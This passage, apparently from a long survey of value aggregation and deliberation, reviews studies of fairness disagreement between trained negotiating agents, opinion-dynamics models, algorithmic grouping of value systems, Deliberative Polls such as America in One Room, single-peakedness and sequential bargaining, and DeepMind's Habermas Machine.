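All this assumes that the parties use the same bargaining solution, but Ruth and Tom have reason to prefer different ones. With both fallbacks at 0, Ruth does best under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution and Tom under the highest sum. When Tom can rent, Ruth prefers the highest sum and Tom prefers Nash's solution. Either could present the solution that favours them as a matter of principle.

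Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when software agents disagree in this way. They have in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and then let them interact. One of their test games has two cooperative outcomes. If both agents choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get 0.

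Maximising the sum of the scores selects B. An egalitarian rule, which raises the lowest score as far as possible, selects S. Nash's solution is to toss a coin that both agents can see, which gives expected scores of 3 and 1.5. All three are respectable ideas of fairness, but if one agent maximises the sum and the other follows the egalitarian rule, both get nothing, even though neither is selfish. This can't happen when the agents' positions are symmetric and they can toss a shared coin, because every impartial rule then selects the same outcome.

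Stastny and colleagues trained agents with methods designed to produce cooperation. Agents trained separately usually cooperated in games with a single obvious way to do so. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse if they had the same idea of fairness and much worse if they had different ones.

In a more complex game, two agents collected coins on a grid. Their combined payoff was highest when they always collected certain coins together, but one agent profited more from these coins. An agent that disliked inequality would let the disadvantaged agent take extra coins alone. Scores near 1 mean the pair came close to the best result under at least one of the two ideas of fairness.

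| | Second agent: highest sum | Second agent: dislikes inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: highest sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent: dislikes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent: accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The mismatched pairs scored 0.12 one way round and 0.92 the other, so disagreeing about fairness doesn't always do harm. When it did, this was partly because the agents were programmed to retaliate against cheating and sometimes wrongly treated the other's idea of fairness as cheating.

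The agents that accept either notion of fairness first check whether the other agent is following a different one. If so, they pick again at random from the notions they accept, and they punish only what still looks like cheating. Making one agent flexible in this way raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

However, a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's rule. Each company would therefore like to send a stubborn agent to meet a flexible one, but if both send stubborn agents with different rules, the original problem remains. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design completely escapes this trade-off.

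Their experiments covered only pairs of agents in simple games. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly and chose from a short list of ideas of fairness that the researchers had written. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss which conditions a bargaining solution should meet, as people might argue over Nash's four. People buying a machine together can already do this, and they are most likely to agree on a rule before they know who will have the better fallback.

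## Several agreements instead of one: grouping people by how far they will concede

Bargaining solutions select one deal that every party prefers to its fallback, but in a town of several thousand people there may be no such deal. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose dividing the population into groups, each of which settles on one value system. Each person states a value system and a limit on how far they will move from it. An algorithm that builds on mathematical models of how people influence one another's opinions then forms the groups.

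### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple way for a group to reach consensus. Each person's opinion is a number. In every round, each person replaces it with a weighted average of everybody's opinions, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the share of trust that person i puts in person j. Each person's shares add up to 1 and never change. The four friends give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If friend 2 puts 0.7 of his trust in himself and 0.1 in each of the others, his weight moves from 0.6 to 0.51 after one round.

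*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) explains when this process ends in consensus. The group reaches consensus from any starting point if, after enough rounds, every two people have been influenced by at least one person in common, directly or through others. Otherwise the group can split. For example, if friends 1 and 2 divide their trust equally between themselves and each other, and friends 3 and 4 do the same, one pair settles permanently at 0.4 and the other at 0.35.

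Consensus can also fail if people become less willing to listen. Suppose one person never moves, and a second gives him a share of trust that shrinks each round. If the share in round t is 1/t, the second person still ends up agreeing with the first, but if it is 1/t², the second person moves only halfway toward the first person's position.

A variant by Friedkin and Johnsen adds a permanent pull back towards each person's initial opinion. In one of their examples, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without the pull they would all finish at 75, because the third person listens to nobody and the others all listen to him. With the pull, a group reaches consensus only if everyone who feels it agreed from the start.

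### Listening only to people who are close enough

In Hegselmann and Krause's own model, *bounded confidence*, trust depends on distance. Each person takes a plain average of all the opinions that lie within a fixed limit of their own, and ignores the rest. The friends' weights for safety show how much the limit matters:

| | Start | End, if the limit is 0.15 | After one round, if the limit is 0.25 | End, if the limit is 0.25 |
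|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Friend 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Friend 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Friend 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

With the lower limit, friend 2 starts too far from the others to join them. With the higher one, he takes friend 4's position into account and moves down to 0.50 in his first step. That puts him within 0.25 of friends 1 and 3 as well, and the whole group merges in the next round.

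Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people with random opinions between 0 and 1. In single runs, a limit of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus. Camps form because people at the extremes have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch together. People in the thinly populated space around these bunches, including some from the centre, then move towards them until a gap wider than the limit opens. If everyone has the same limit, the two sides never influence each other again. The process always stops after a finite number of rounds. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates the known result that the final camps lie further apart than the limit.

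In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) withdrew the suggestion that more tolerance always brings people closer to consensus. The transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", and a group that reaches consensus under one limit can fail to reach it under a higher one. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions a case he found in which raising the limit slightly turns a consensus into five camps.

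If people have different limits, one person can listen to another who doesn't listen back, and the process may never stop. Researchers had long conjectured that the process would stop, but *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, 2026) gives an example with six people whose opinions repeat every ten rounds.

All of these are models of influence, and how much real discussions change people's opinions is a separate, empirical question.

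### A single consensus, and when to avoid it

The main alternative to forming groups is to compute one value system for everybody. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, do this using an adjustable ethical setting, p. They choose the consensus that gives the lowest total when each person's distance from it is raised to the power p and the results are added. Setting p to 1 gives the utilitarian consensus, and setting it to 2 gives the ordinary average. As p grows, large distances count for more, and the result approaches the egalitarian consensus.

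In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) suggest choosing a method with a low p where opinions are fairly uniform and a high p where a minority needs protection. For example, a proposal to replace stairs with ramps would rarely win a vote, because it matters enormously to a few residents and hardly at all to the rest. The right p also depends on who took part. If richer residents are more likely to participate, a moderately high p might correct the imbalance, though they admit that finding the right number is difficult.

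If two people both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control, an averaged meaning of "security" suits neither. Abia and colleagues therefore recommend averaging people's interpretations only if they are already similar. If the interpretations are opposed, the organisers should fix one meaning for everybody or split the value in two, for example into "public security" and "private security". They could also leave the value out of the consensus or accept several consensuses.

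The guidelines also cover deliberation as an alternative to computation. Deliberation encourages voluntary compromise, but it is slow, its results vary from one discussion to the next, and pressure to agree can silence dissenters.

### How the groups form

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues take the option of several consensuses. Each person, or a software agent on their behalf, starts with a table of ratings X, a list of weights Ω, and a limit for each. The algorithm repeats four steps:

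1. It links two people if their current ratings and their current weights are both closer than the smaller of their two limits.
2. Each person moves a little towards everyone they have a link with.
3. Each person also moves a little back towards their original position.
4. The algorithm checks all the distances again, breaks links that now exceed a limit and adds any new ones.

For the ratings, steps 2 and 3 look like this, and the rule for the weights has the same form:

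Xᵢ(t+1) = P[ Xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ (Xⱼ(t) − Xᵢ(t)) + α(t) ∇uᵢ(Xᵢ(t)) ]

The sum runs over the people linked to person i, and the small number ε sets how far they move towards one another. The utility uᵢ measures how close a set of ratings is to the person's original ratings, and its gradient ∇uᵢ points back towards those original ratings. P moves any rating outside the permitted scale back onto it.

The backward pull resembles Friedkin and Johnsen's, but its strength α(t) shrinks towards zero so that linked people can end up with the same value system. It must not shrink too fast. A strength proportional to 1/t works, but 1/t² could let the group settle before it has found its best compromise. Under these conditions, everyone in a group converges on the value system with the highest total utility for its members. This assumes that each final group stays connected, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues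 do not prove. The links in their model run both ways, so Etesami and Touri's endless cycle doesn't automatically apply.

The example of the friends shows how the limits work, using invented limits, with those for the weights set high enough not to matter. The distance between two tables of ratings is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Friends 1 and 2 are 8.1 apart, and friends 1 and 4 are 14.7 apart. If everyone's limit is 7, friends 2, 3 and 4, the same three who could do better by leaving friend 1 behind, form a group that prefers car sharing. Friend 1 is left on his own with the private car.

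If everyone's limit is 8.5, friend 1 is linked to friend 2, who is also linked to the other two. If they move in small steps, the distances shrink until all four share one set of ratings, in which car sharing beats the private car on every value, the reverse of what friend 1 thinks. The shared ratings are also 8.6 away from his original ones, which is beyond his limit. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an acceptable agreement as one within each member's limit of their own value system, but the links depend only on how far apart people are now. Someone who moves gradually towards people nearby can therefore pass their limit without breaking a link. A final check against each person's original ratings would catch this.

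Distance is also a poor predictor of whether a consensus will change someone's choice. The limits are meant to implement Abia and colleagues' principle of *minimal decision divergence*, that the choices a consensus leads to should differ as little as possible from the ones individuals would make. But friend 2 prefers car sharing only narrowly, 4.4 to 3.6. If a group raised his rating of the private car's safety by 1.4 points and changed nothing else, its choice would differ from his, whereas lowering friend 1's rating of it by 6 points would not change friend 1's choice.

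### Why overstating pays

The utility function gives people more influence over the ratings for values they care about. For one rating, a person's utility is −((x − xᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ))², where x is the group's rating, xᵢ is the person's own, and wᵢ is the weight they give the value. The higher the weight, the faster utility falls as the group's rating moves away from the person's own.

Take the safety of the private car, with only friends 1 and 2 in the group. Friend 1 rates it 7 and gives safety a weight of 0.2, while friend 2 rates it 3 and gives safety 0.6. Their total utility is

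−((x − 7)/0.8)² − ((x − 3)/0.4)²

which is highest at x = 3.8. Friend 2's rating counts four times as much as friend 1's, because his denominator is half the size.

Suppose friend 1 claims that he also gives safety a weight of 0.6. The two ratings then count equally, and the answer becomes 5. If he claims 0.8, it becomes 6.2. He gets a rating closer to his own by pretending to care more about safety than he does.

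Weights must add up to 1, so the lie reduces his influence over power and tradition, but he still benefits from it. If he claims the same weights as friend 2, the private car's lead over car sharing in their joint value system grows from about 2.0 to 2.6. Copying those weights also reduces the distance between him and friend 2, which makes a link more likely.

The method has a privacy advantage because no central server needs to hold everyone's values. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest this would suit medical and defence applications. But people still have to reveal their positions to anyone they might link with, and in the first round they reveal their true starting positions. In both of the studies below, every agent could contact every other.

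### Dutch energy policy and European values

The first study used data from a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the Netherlands. Participants assessed six energy policies and picked the reasons for their assessments. Other researchers had already used these answers to estimate value systems for 876 participants, covering five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. The ratings showed only whether a value was relevant to a policy (1) or not (0). A policy doesn't necessarily serve a value that is relevant to it, since someone might consider the landscape relevant to wind farms because the turbines would spoil it.

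The second study treated 36 countries as individuals, using data from the 2017 European Values Study. A country's weights were its shares of religious and non-religious respondents. Its ratings came from each group's views on divorce and on same-sex couples as parents.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of value systems and set limits on how far people would concede at the first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum of those distances. The people themselves had not said how far they would concede, and everyone in a run had the same limits.

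| Limits | Dutch participants: groups | Average distance within groups (ratings; weights) | Countries: groups | Average distance within groups (ratings; weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 0.29; 0.02 | 11 | 0.10; 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84; 0.08 | 2 | 0.52; 0.16 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86; 0.12 | 1 | 0.84; 0.33 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47; 0.25 | not run | not run |

The numbers of groups therefore reflect how spread out the value systems were, and are little evidence of anyone's willingness to compromise. With the limit at the maximum distance, a single group is almost guaranteed. There was also less variety than the figure of 45 groups suggests, because one group was large and the others were much smaller. The small groups often had a single member, who had not reached an agreement with anybody.

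People had higher utilities in groups than under Lera-Leri and colleagues' single consensus, and fewer had very low ones. The egalitarian consensus did keep the Dutch participants' utilities for the ratings within a narrow range, from −12.33 to −8, but most people did better in groups. Some of this improvement comes from how utility is defined. It measures closeness to one's own value system, with no penalty for failing to agree, so dividing people into more groups will tend to raise it, and 876 groups of one would score perfectly.

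At the median limit, the countries split into a more religious group, mostly in Eastern Europe but including Italy and Portugal, and a more permissive group, mostly in Western Europe. The paper reports that the religious group was more favourable to both divorce and same-sex parents. That would be surprising, and it may come from swapped labels or a reversed scale.

### Eight agreements and one energy plan

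Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues regard the median limit as the best for the Dutch data, because it gives nearly the same range of utilities as the lowest limit with far fewer groups. They then ranked the six policies for each of the eight groups with TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to an imaginary ideal and far from an imaginary worst case. Counting the top and bottom places gives this picture:

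| Policy | First or joint first | Last or joint last |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 2 groups | 3 groups |
| Residents generate their own energy | 2 groups | 4 groups |
| The market decides | 2 groups | 2 groups |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 2 groups | 3 groups |
| Focus on energy storage | 2 groups | 1 group |
| Supply the rest of the Netherlands | 3 groups | 1 group |

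Every policy is the favourite, or joint favourite, of at least two groups, but whichever one an AI system advising the municipality adopted, at least one group would get its last choice.

Sometimes each group can have its own agreement. The two communities that used the uHelp app meant different things by fairness, so the app can apply a different rule in each. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different parts of the municipality, if members of a group tend to live near one another. They also suggest marketing and election campaigns aimed at particular groups, but these would use people's values to persuade them without resolving any disagreement between the groups.

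When only one action can be taken, the groups still need a way to choose it. If they vote, they must first settle whether each group gets one vote or one per member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues don't report the sizes of the eight groups, so the three that favour supplying the rest of the country might contain most of the participants or very few. Giving each group one vote would also reward people for claiming they will concede little, since a faction that split in two would double its votes.

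Negotiation looks more promising, because eight representatives can bargain in a way that 876 people can't. They could combine parts of several policies, such as storage run by the municipality alongside panels owned by residents. But each representative would be defending a value system that an algorithm had computed and no member had approved. Before the talks began, the municipality could show people their group's ranking, ask whether they accept it, and ask those who don't how far they would actually concede.

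## Deliberative Polls: what discussion does to a random sample of citizens

The models in the previous section assume a rule for how people influence one another, whereas a *Deliberative Poll* measures how discussion affects their opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public before and after a weekend of discussion.

### The procedure

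Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the main steps:

1. The organisers recruit a random sample that resembles the population and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with differing views checks it for balance and accuracy.
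3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, which the organisers put together at random. Moderators try to cover the arguments on both sides and keep their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

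Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't vote and aren't asked to reach a consensus, so the poll doesn't produce an agreement. It could supply better-informed answers for an aggregation rule, or identify the issues that people still need to negotiate. The discussion seems essential, since earlier polls found little or no change among people who only received information.

### America in One Room

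In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas. They spent a long weekend in groups of about 13, discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The control group had 844 members.

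Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans started at the other. Most members of each party who took a side were also on the same side of the scale as their party's extreme group. The table gives the average ratings for six of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
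|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
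| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Compared with the control group, whose views hardly changed, the Republicans and Democrats who deliberated moved significantly closer, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some shifts were very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the savings bonds fell from 62% to 21%.

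On 19 of the 26 proposals, both parties' average positions moved in the same direction, and the gap usually narrowed because one party moved further. Concessions would have moved the parties towards each other, so the pattern looks more like a response to shared arguments or information. A slanted briefing could have had the same effect, but the slant would have had to vary by topic, because participants moved left on immigration and right on several economic proposals.

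People who began at 0 or 10 also came closer together on all 26 proposals. They had no room to become more extreme, but neither did their counterparts in the control group, and the difference between the two groups was significant on every proposal. The parties came significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not sharply divided them.

Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 on a "feeling thermometer", and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed.

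### Mixed groups and like-minded groups

Discussion can also widen disagreement between groups. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 people in Colorado discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Each group included only residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or only residents of Colorado Springs, which is more conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group also became more uniform.

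*Group polarisation* is the tendency of people who already lean one way to move further that way when they talk to one another. Sunstein gives two causes. Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views to match those of the people around them.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the design of a Deliberative Poll weakens both causes. Mixed groups, a balanced briefing and opposing experts expose people to arguments they may never have taken seriously. Participants fill in questionnaires privately and are never asked for a show of hands, which reduces the pressure to conform. The moderators also seem to have stayed neutral, since more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

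America in One Room can't show which of these features mattered, because the control group had no discussion at all. Its groups were mixed, which is the most obvious difference from Colorado. But mixing didn't moderate everybody. On four of the five polarised immigration proposals, Democrats moved further towards the end of the scale they already favoured.

The Colorado result suggests a risk in sorting a population into like-minded groups, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues do. If the eight groups of Dutch participants met separately to discuss energy policy, their views might move further apart, which would make it harder for their representatives to agree on one plan.

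### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the participants' averages:

| | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
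| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change in participants' views had disappeared, and the rest appears to vanish in comparison with the control group. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had faded too. Participants had gone back to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. Tzeng and Dignum expect people who compromise to drift back to their own values, but these participants drifted back even though nobody had asked them to compromise.

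In October 2020, a year after the event, 59.5% of participants planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about politics, and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing.

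The raw difference probably overstates the effect, because participants started out slightly more liberal than the control group and the share of Republicans among them was about five percentage points lower. Fishkin and colleagues also built a statistical model from the control group that used people's backgrounds and initial opinions to predict how they would vote. Its predictions were close for most participants. The extra support for Biden came mainly from people near the middle of the policy scale.

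Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to earlier opinions doesn't undermine a Deliberative Poll as a form of consultation, because the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a good defence when the poll informs a single decision, but a weaker one when an AI system will act on the result for years. People's opinions were better informed at the end of the weekend, but a system that followed them ten months later would be acting on views that many of those people no longer held. Its operators could repeat the poll periodically to learn at least which changes last.

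### Agreeing on what the choice is about

A group that still disagrees can settle a question by majority vote, but voting can break down when there are more than two options. Suppose three people rank three sources of energy:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| Person 2 | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Person 3 | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Coal beats gas by two votes to one, gas beats wind, and wind beats coal. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would prefer something else. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also decide the outcome. If the group compares coal with gas and then puts the winner against wind, wind wins. If it starts with gas and wind, coal wins.

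List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, suggest that discussion can prevent this without making people agree on the answer. In their energy example, people come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and pollution. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas lies in between. Someone who wants wind because it is clean should then prefer gas to coal. If person 3 changes his ranking to wind, gas, coal, gas beats each of the other options by two votes to one, even though all three people keep their original first choices.

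Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed in a line so that each person has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. This rules out a cycle. When an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourites, the middle voter and everyone to the right prefer the middle voter's favourite to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options on the right. The middle voter's favourite therefore beats every other option, and it is also a natural compromise.

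Agreement on how to line up the options is called *meta-agreement*. Large groups rarely achieve it completely, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same line. In the energy example, this share rises from two thirds to the whole group. They found that the share tended to rise after discussion in Deliberative Polls. It rose more on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have learned more. Agreement on the answer itself didn't generally increase.

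List and colleagues had expected less change on prominent issues because people have already discussed them in everyday life. Few people have debated how long a home assistant should keep its recordings, so a weekend of discussion may help most with questions like this.

Meta-agreement can be a lot to ask, though. Person 3 may have ranked gas last because it comes from a hostile country. His original ranking would then make sense, and treating the choice as a trade-off between cost and pollution would leave out something he values. The people who write the briefing partly control which values the group considers.

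Discussion can also create cycles. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revised their rankings rationally in response to one another. In general, the groups moved closer to *single-plateaued* preferences, a condition related to single-peakedness that allows people to have several adjacent options tied as favourites. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to produce cyclic group preferences, whether or not the members reached a meta-agreement.

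This bias may be common when people disagree about values, because Kouzakova and colleagues found that people feel more personally involved in those disagreements than in conflicts of interest. The simulations can't show how strong the bias is in real groups.

### Bargaining two at a time

Deliberative Polls are expensive, and some questions have too many possible answers to put on a questionnaire. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, propose a procedure in which only two people need to talk at a time:

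1. The organisers pick two people at random and show them the current proposal. The first proposal is some member's favourite.
2. The two people bargain. If they can't agree on a change, the current proposal stands.
3. The result becomes the current proposal for the next random pair.

Fain and colleagues assume that each pair reaches the Nash solution, with the current proposal as their fallback. Suppose a town is deciding how many days to keep footage from street cameras, and the current proposal is 25. Two residents who would prefer 5 and 10 settle on 10, because the one who wants 10 is less unhappy with 25 and so has the stronger bargaining position. If the next two want 2 and 20, they keep the proposal at 10, because any change would make one of them worse off. A third pair who want 12 and 18 move it to 12. The result is always the median of the pair's two preferred numbers and the current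 proposal.

Fain and colleagues score an outcome by adding up its distances from everybody's favourite and dividing by the lowest total that any option could achieve. This ratio is called the *distortion*, and a perfect score is 1. They prove that the expected distortion approaches a value no higher than 1.208, so the total distance is on average at most about 21% above the lowest possible. Nine rounds are enough to bring the expected distortion below 1.22, and they need at most 20 people, however large the town is. No rule that always picks one member's favourite can guarantee a distortion below 2.

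The bound holds only if the options form a *median graph*, in which, for any three options, exactly one option lies on a shortest route between each pair of them. Lines and grids meet this condition, so the town could bargain over the number of days and the number of cameras together. A set of only three options, each equally different from the other two, does not. For any other set of options with consistent distances between them, Fain and colleagues guarantee only that the distortion is at most 3.

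A median graph also always has an option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote. The stronger guarantee therefore covers only cases in which voting could also have found a winner, if someone had first listed all the options. Sequential deliberation doesn't need such a list, because each pair can come up with its own proposal.

The procedure also gives people little reason to lie. The resident who wants 5 days can't get a result below 10 by claiming to want 0, whereas exaggerating does help under the weighted averages in the previous section. Fain and colleagues prove that, on a median graph, nobody gains by misreporting their favourite if everyone else reports truthfully. The proof assumes that people report their favourites to a platform that calculates the result, so it doesn't cover bluffing in conversation. The distortion measure also counts a day of footage the same for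 everyone, including a resident hiding from a stalker.

Besides serving as a fallback, the current proposal may also influence the positions people state. Tu and Goel (2026) give the example of a professor who drafts a rule for a research lab and asks pairs of students to revise it. The students may hesitate to make large changes, because these take effort and could cause a confrontation. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* models this by moving each person's stated position part of the way towards the current proposal. If the first two residents in the camera example shift halfway, they settle on 17.5 days instead of 10.

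This *anchoring* makes the first draft matter for longer. Without it, the expected effect of starting from a different draft at least halves in every round. If people shift halfway, the effect may shrink by only a quarter per round. But anchoring also makes later results depend less on which pair came last. If favourites are spread evenly along a line, the long-run distortion is about 1.14 without anchoring and at most 1.06 with a halfway shift. The worst case over all populations is about 1.21 either way. These results cover only choices along a line, with the same degree of anchoring for everyone.

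### Groups of three or four

Slightly larger groups can improve on voting even when the options don't form a median graph. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) analyzes a procedure in which many small groups each compare two options. The option that wins the most head-to-head contests becomes the group decision. Without discussion, no voting rule that uses only people's rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3, or below 2.11 if the rule uses chance.

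With groups of three, the guarantee improves to 2.78 if each group picks the option with the smaller total distance to its members. With groups of four, it improves to 1.91 if instead an option's chance of winning depends on how strongly its supporters prefer it. Both models assume that a group takes account of how much its members care, which a ranking can't express. Members would therefore have to be honest about how much they care, because anyone who exaggerated could change the result.

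Goel and colleagues favour small groups partly because psychologists have found that people start to conform in groups of around five. They also cite research suggesting that conversation becomes more superficial in groups of more than eight. The groups in America in One Room had about 13 members, so the private questionnaires are especially important.

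## The Habermas Machine: an AI that drafts a group's common statement

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, uses the written opinions of a small group to draft a text for all of them to accept. A Deliberative Poll requires no such text because it ends with private questionnaires. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, by their summary, proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

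Group members never talk to one another. The machine works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then makes a proposal intended to suit them all.

### From opinions to a statement

Groups usually have five members and spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. An LLM drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
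3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the selected statement.
7. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those.
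8. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Tessler and colleagues trained both models on responses from 2,473 earlier participants. The drafting model learned from statements people had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from people's rankings.

The voting rule is the *Schulze method*, which compares the candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats each of the others by a majority wins. If there is a Condorcet cycle, the size of the majorities decides. Suppose three people rank three drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. A also beats C indirectly, through B, and the method treats such a chain as only as strong as its weakest step. Five people support each step, more than the four who prefer C to A, so A wins.

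The Schulze method also handles near-copies well, which an LLM is likely to produce when it drafts 16 statements on one question. If the machine counted only first choices, three near-copies could split the votes of three people and lose to a draft that the other two prefer. Under the Schulze method, each copy still beats that draft three to two.

### Comparison with human mediators

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This lead is modest, the mediators weren't professionals, and the experiment compared only first drafts, without the critiques.

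The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after an adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The article's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, but the raters found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority view.

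In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether they liked it better simply because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. These people preferred the statements that did.

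### Whether people changed their minds

Participants also rated their agreement with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of its members on each side. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40 points, so this rise is about what you would get if one person joined the larger side in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

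Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Reading other people's views alone was not enough to raise agreement. Agreement did rise when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

Participants rated their positions right after the session, and the article reports no later survey. America in One Room gave people a whole weekend of discussion, and most of the opinion change had disappeared ten months later, so an hour with the Habermas Machine may well have a temporary effect too. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) still treat long-term acceptance as an open question. They suggest that people may need to build trust in one another, which is difficult if they never meet.

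### Majorities and minorities
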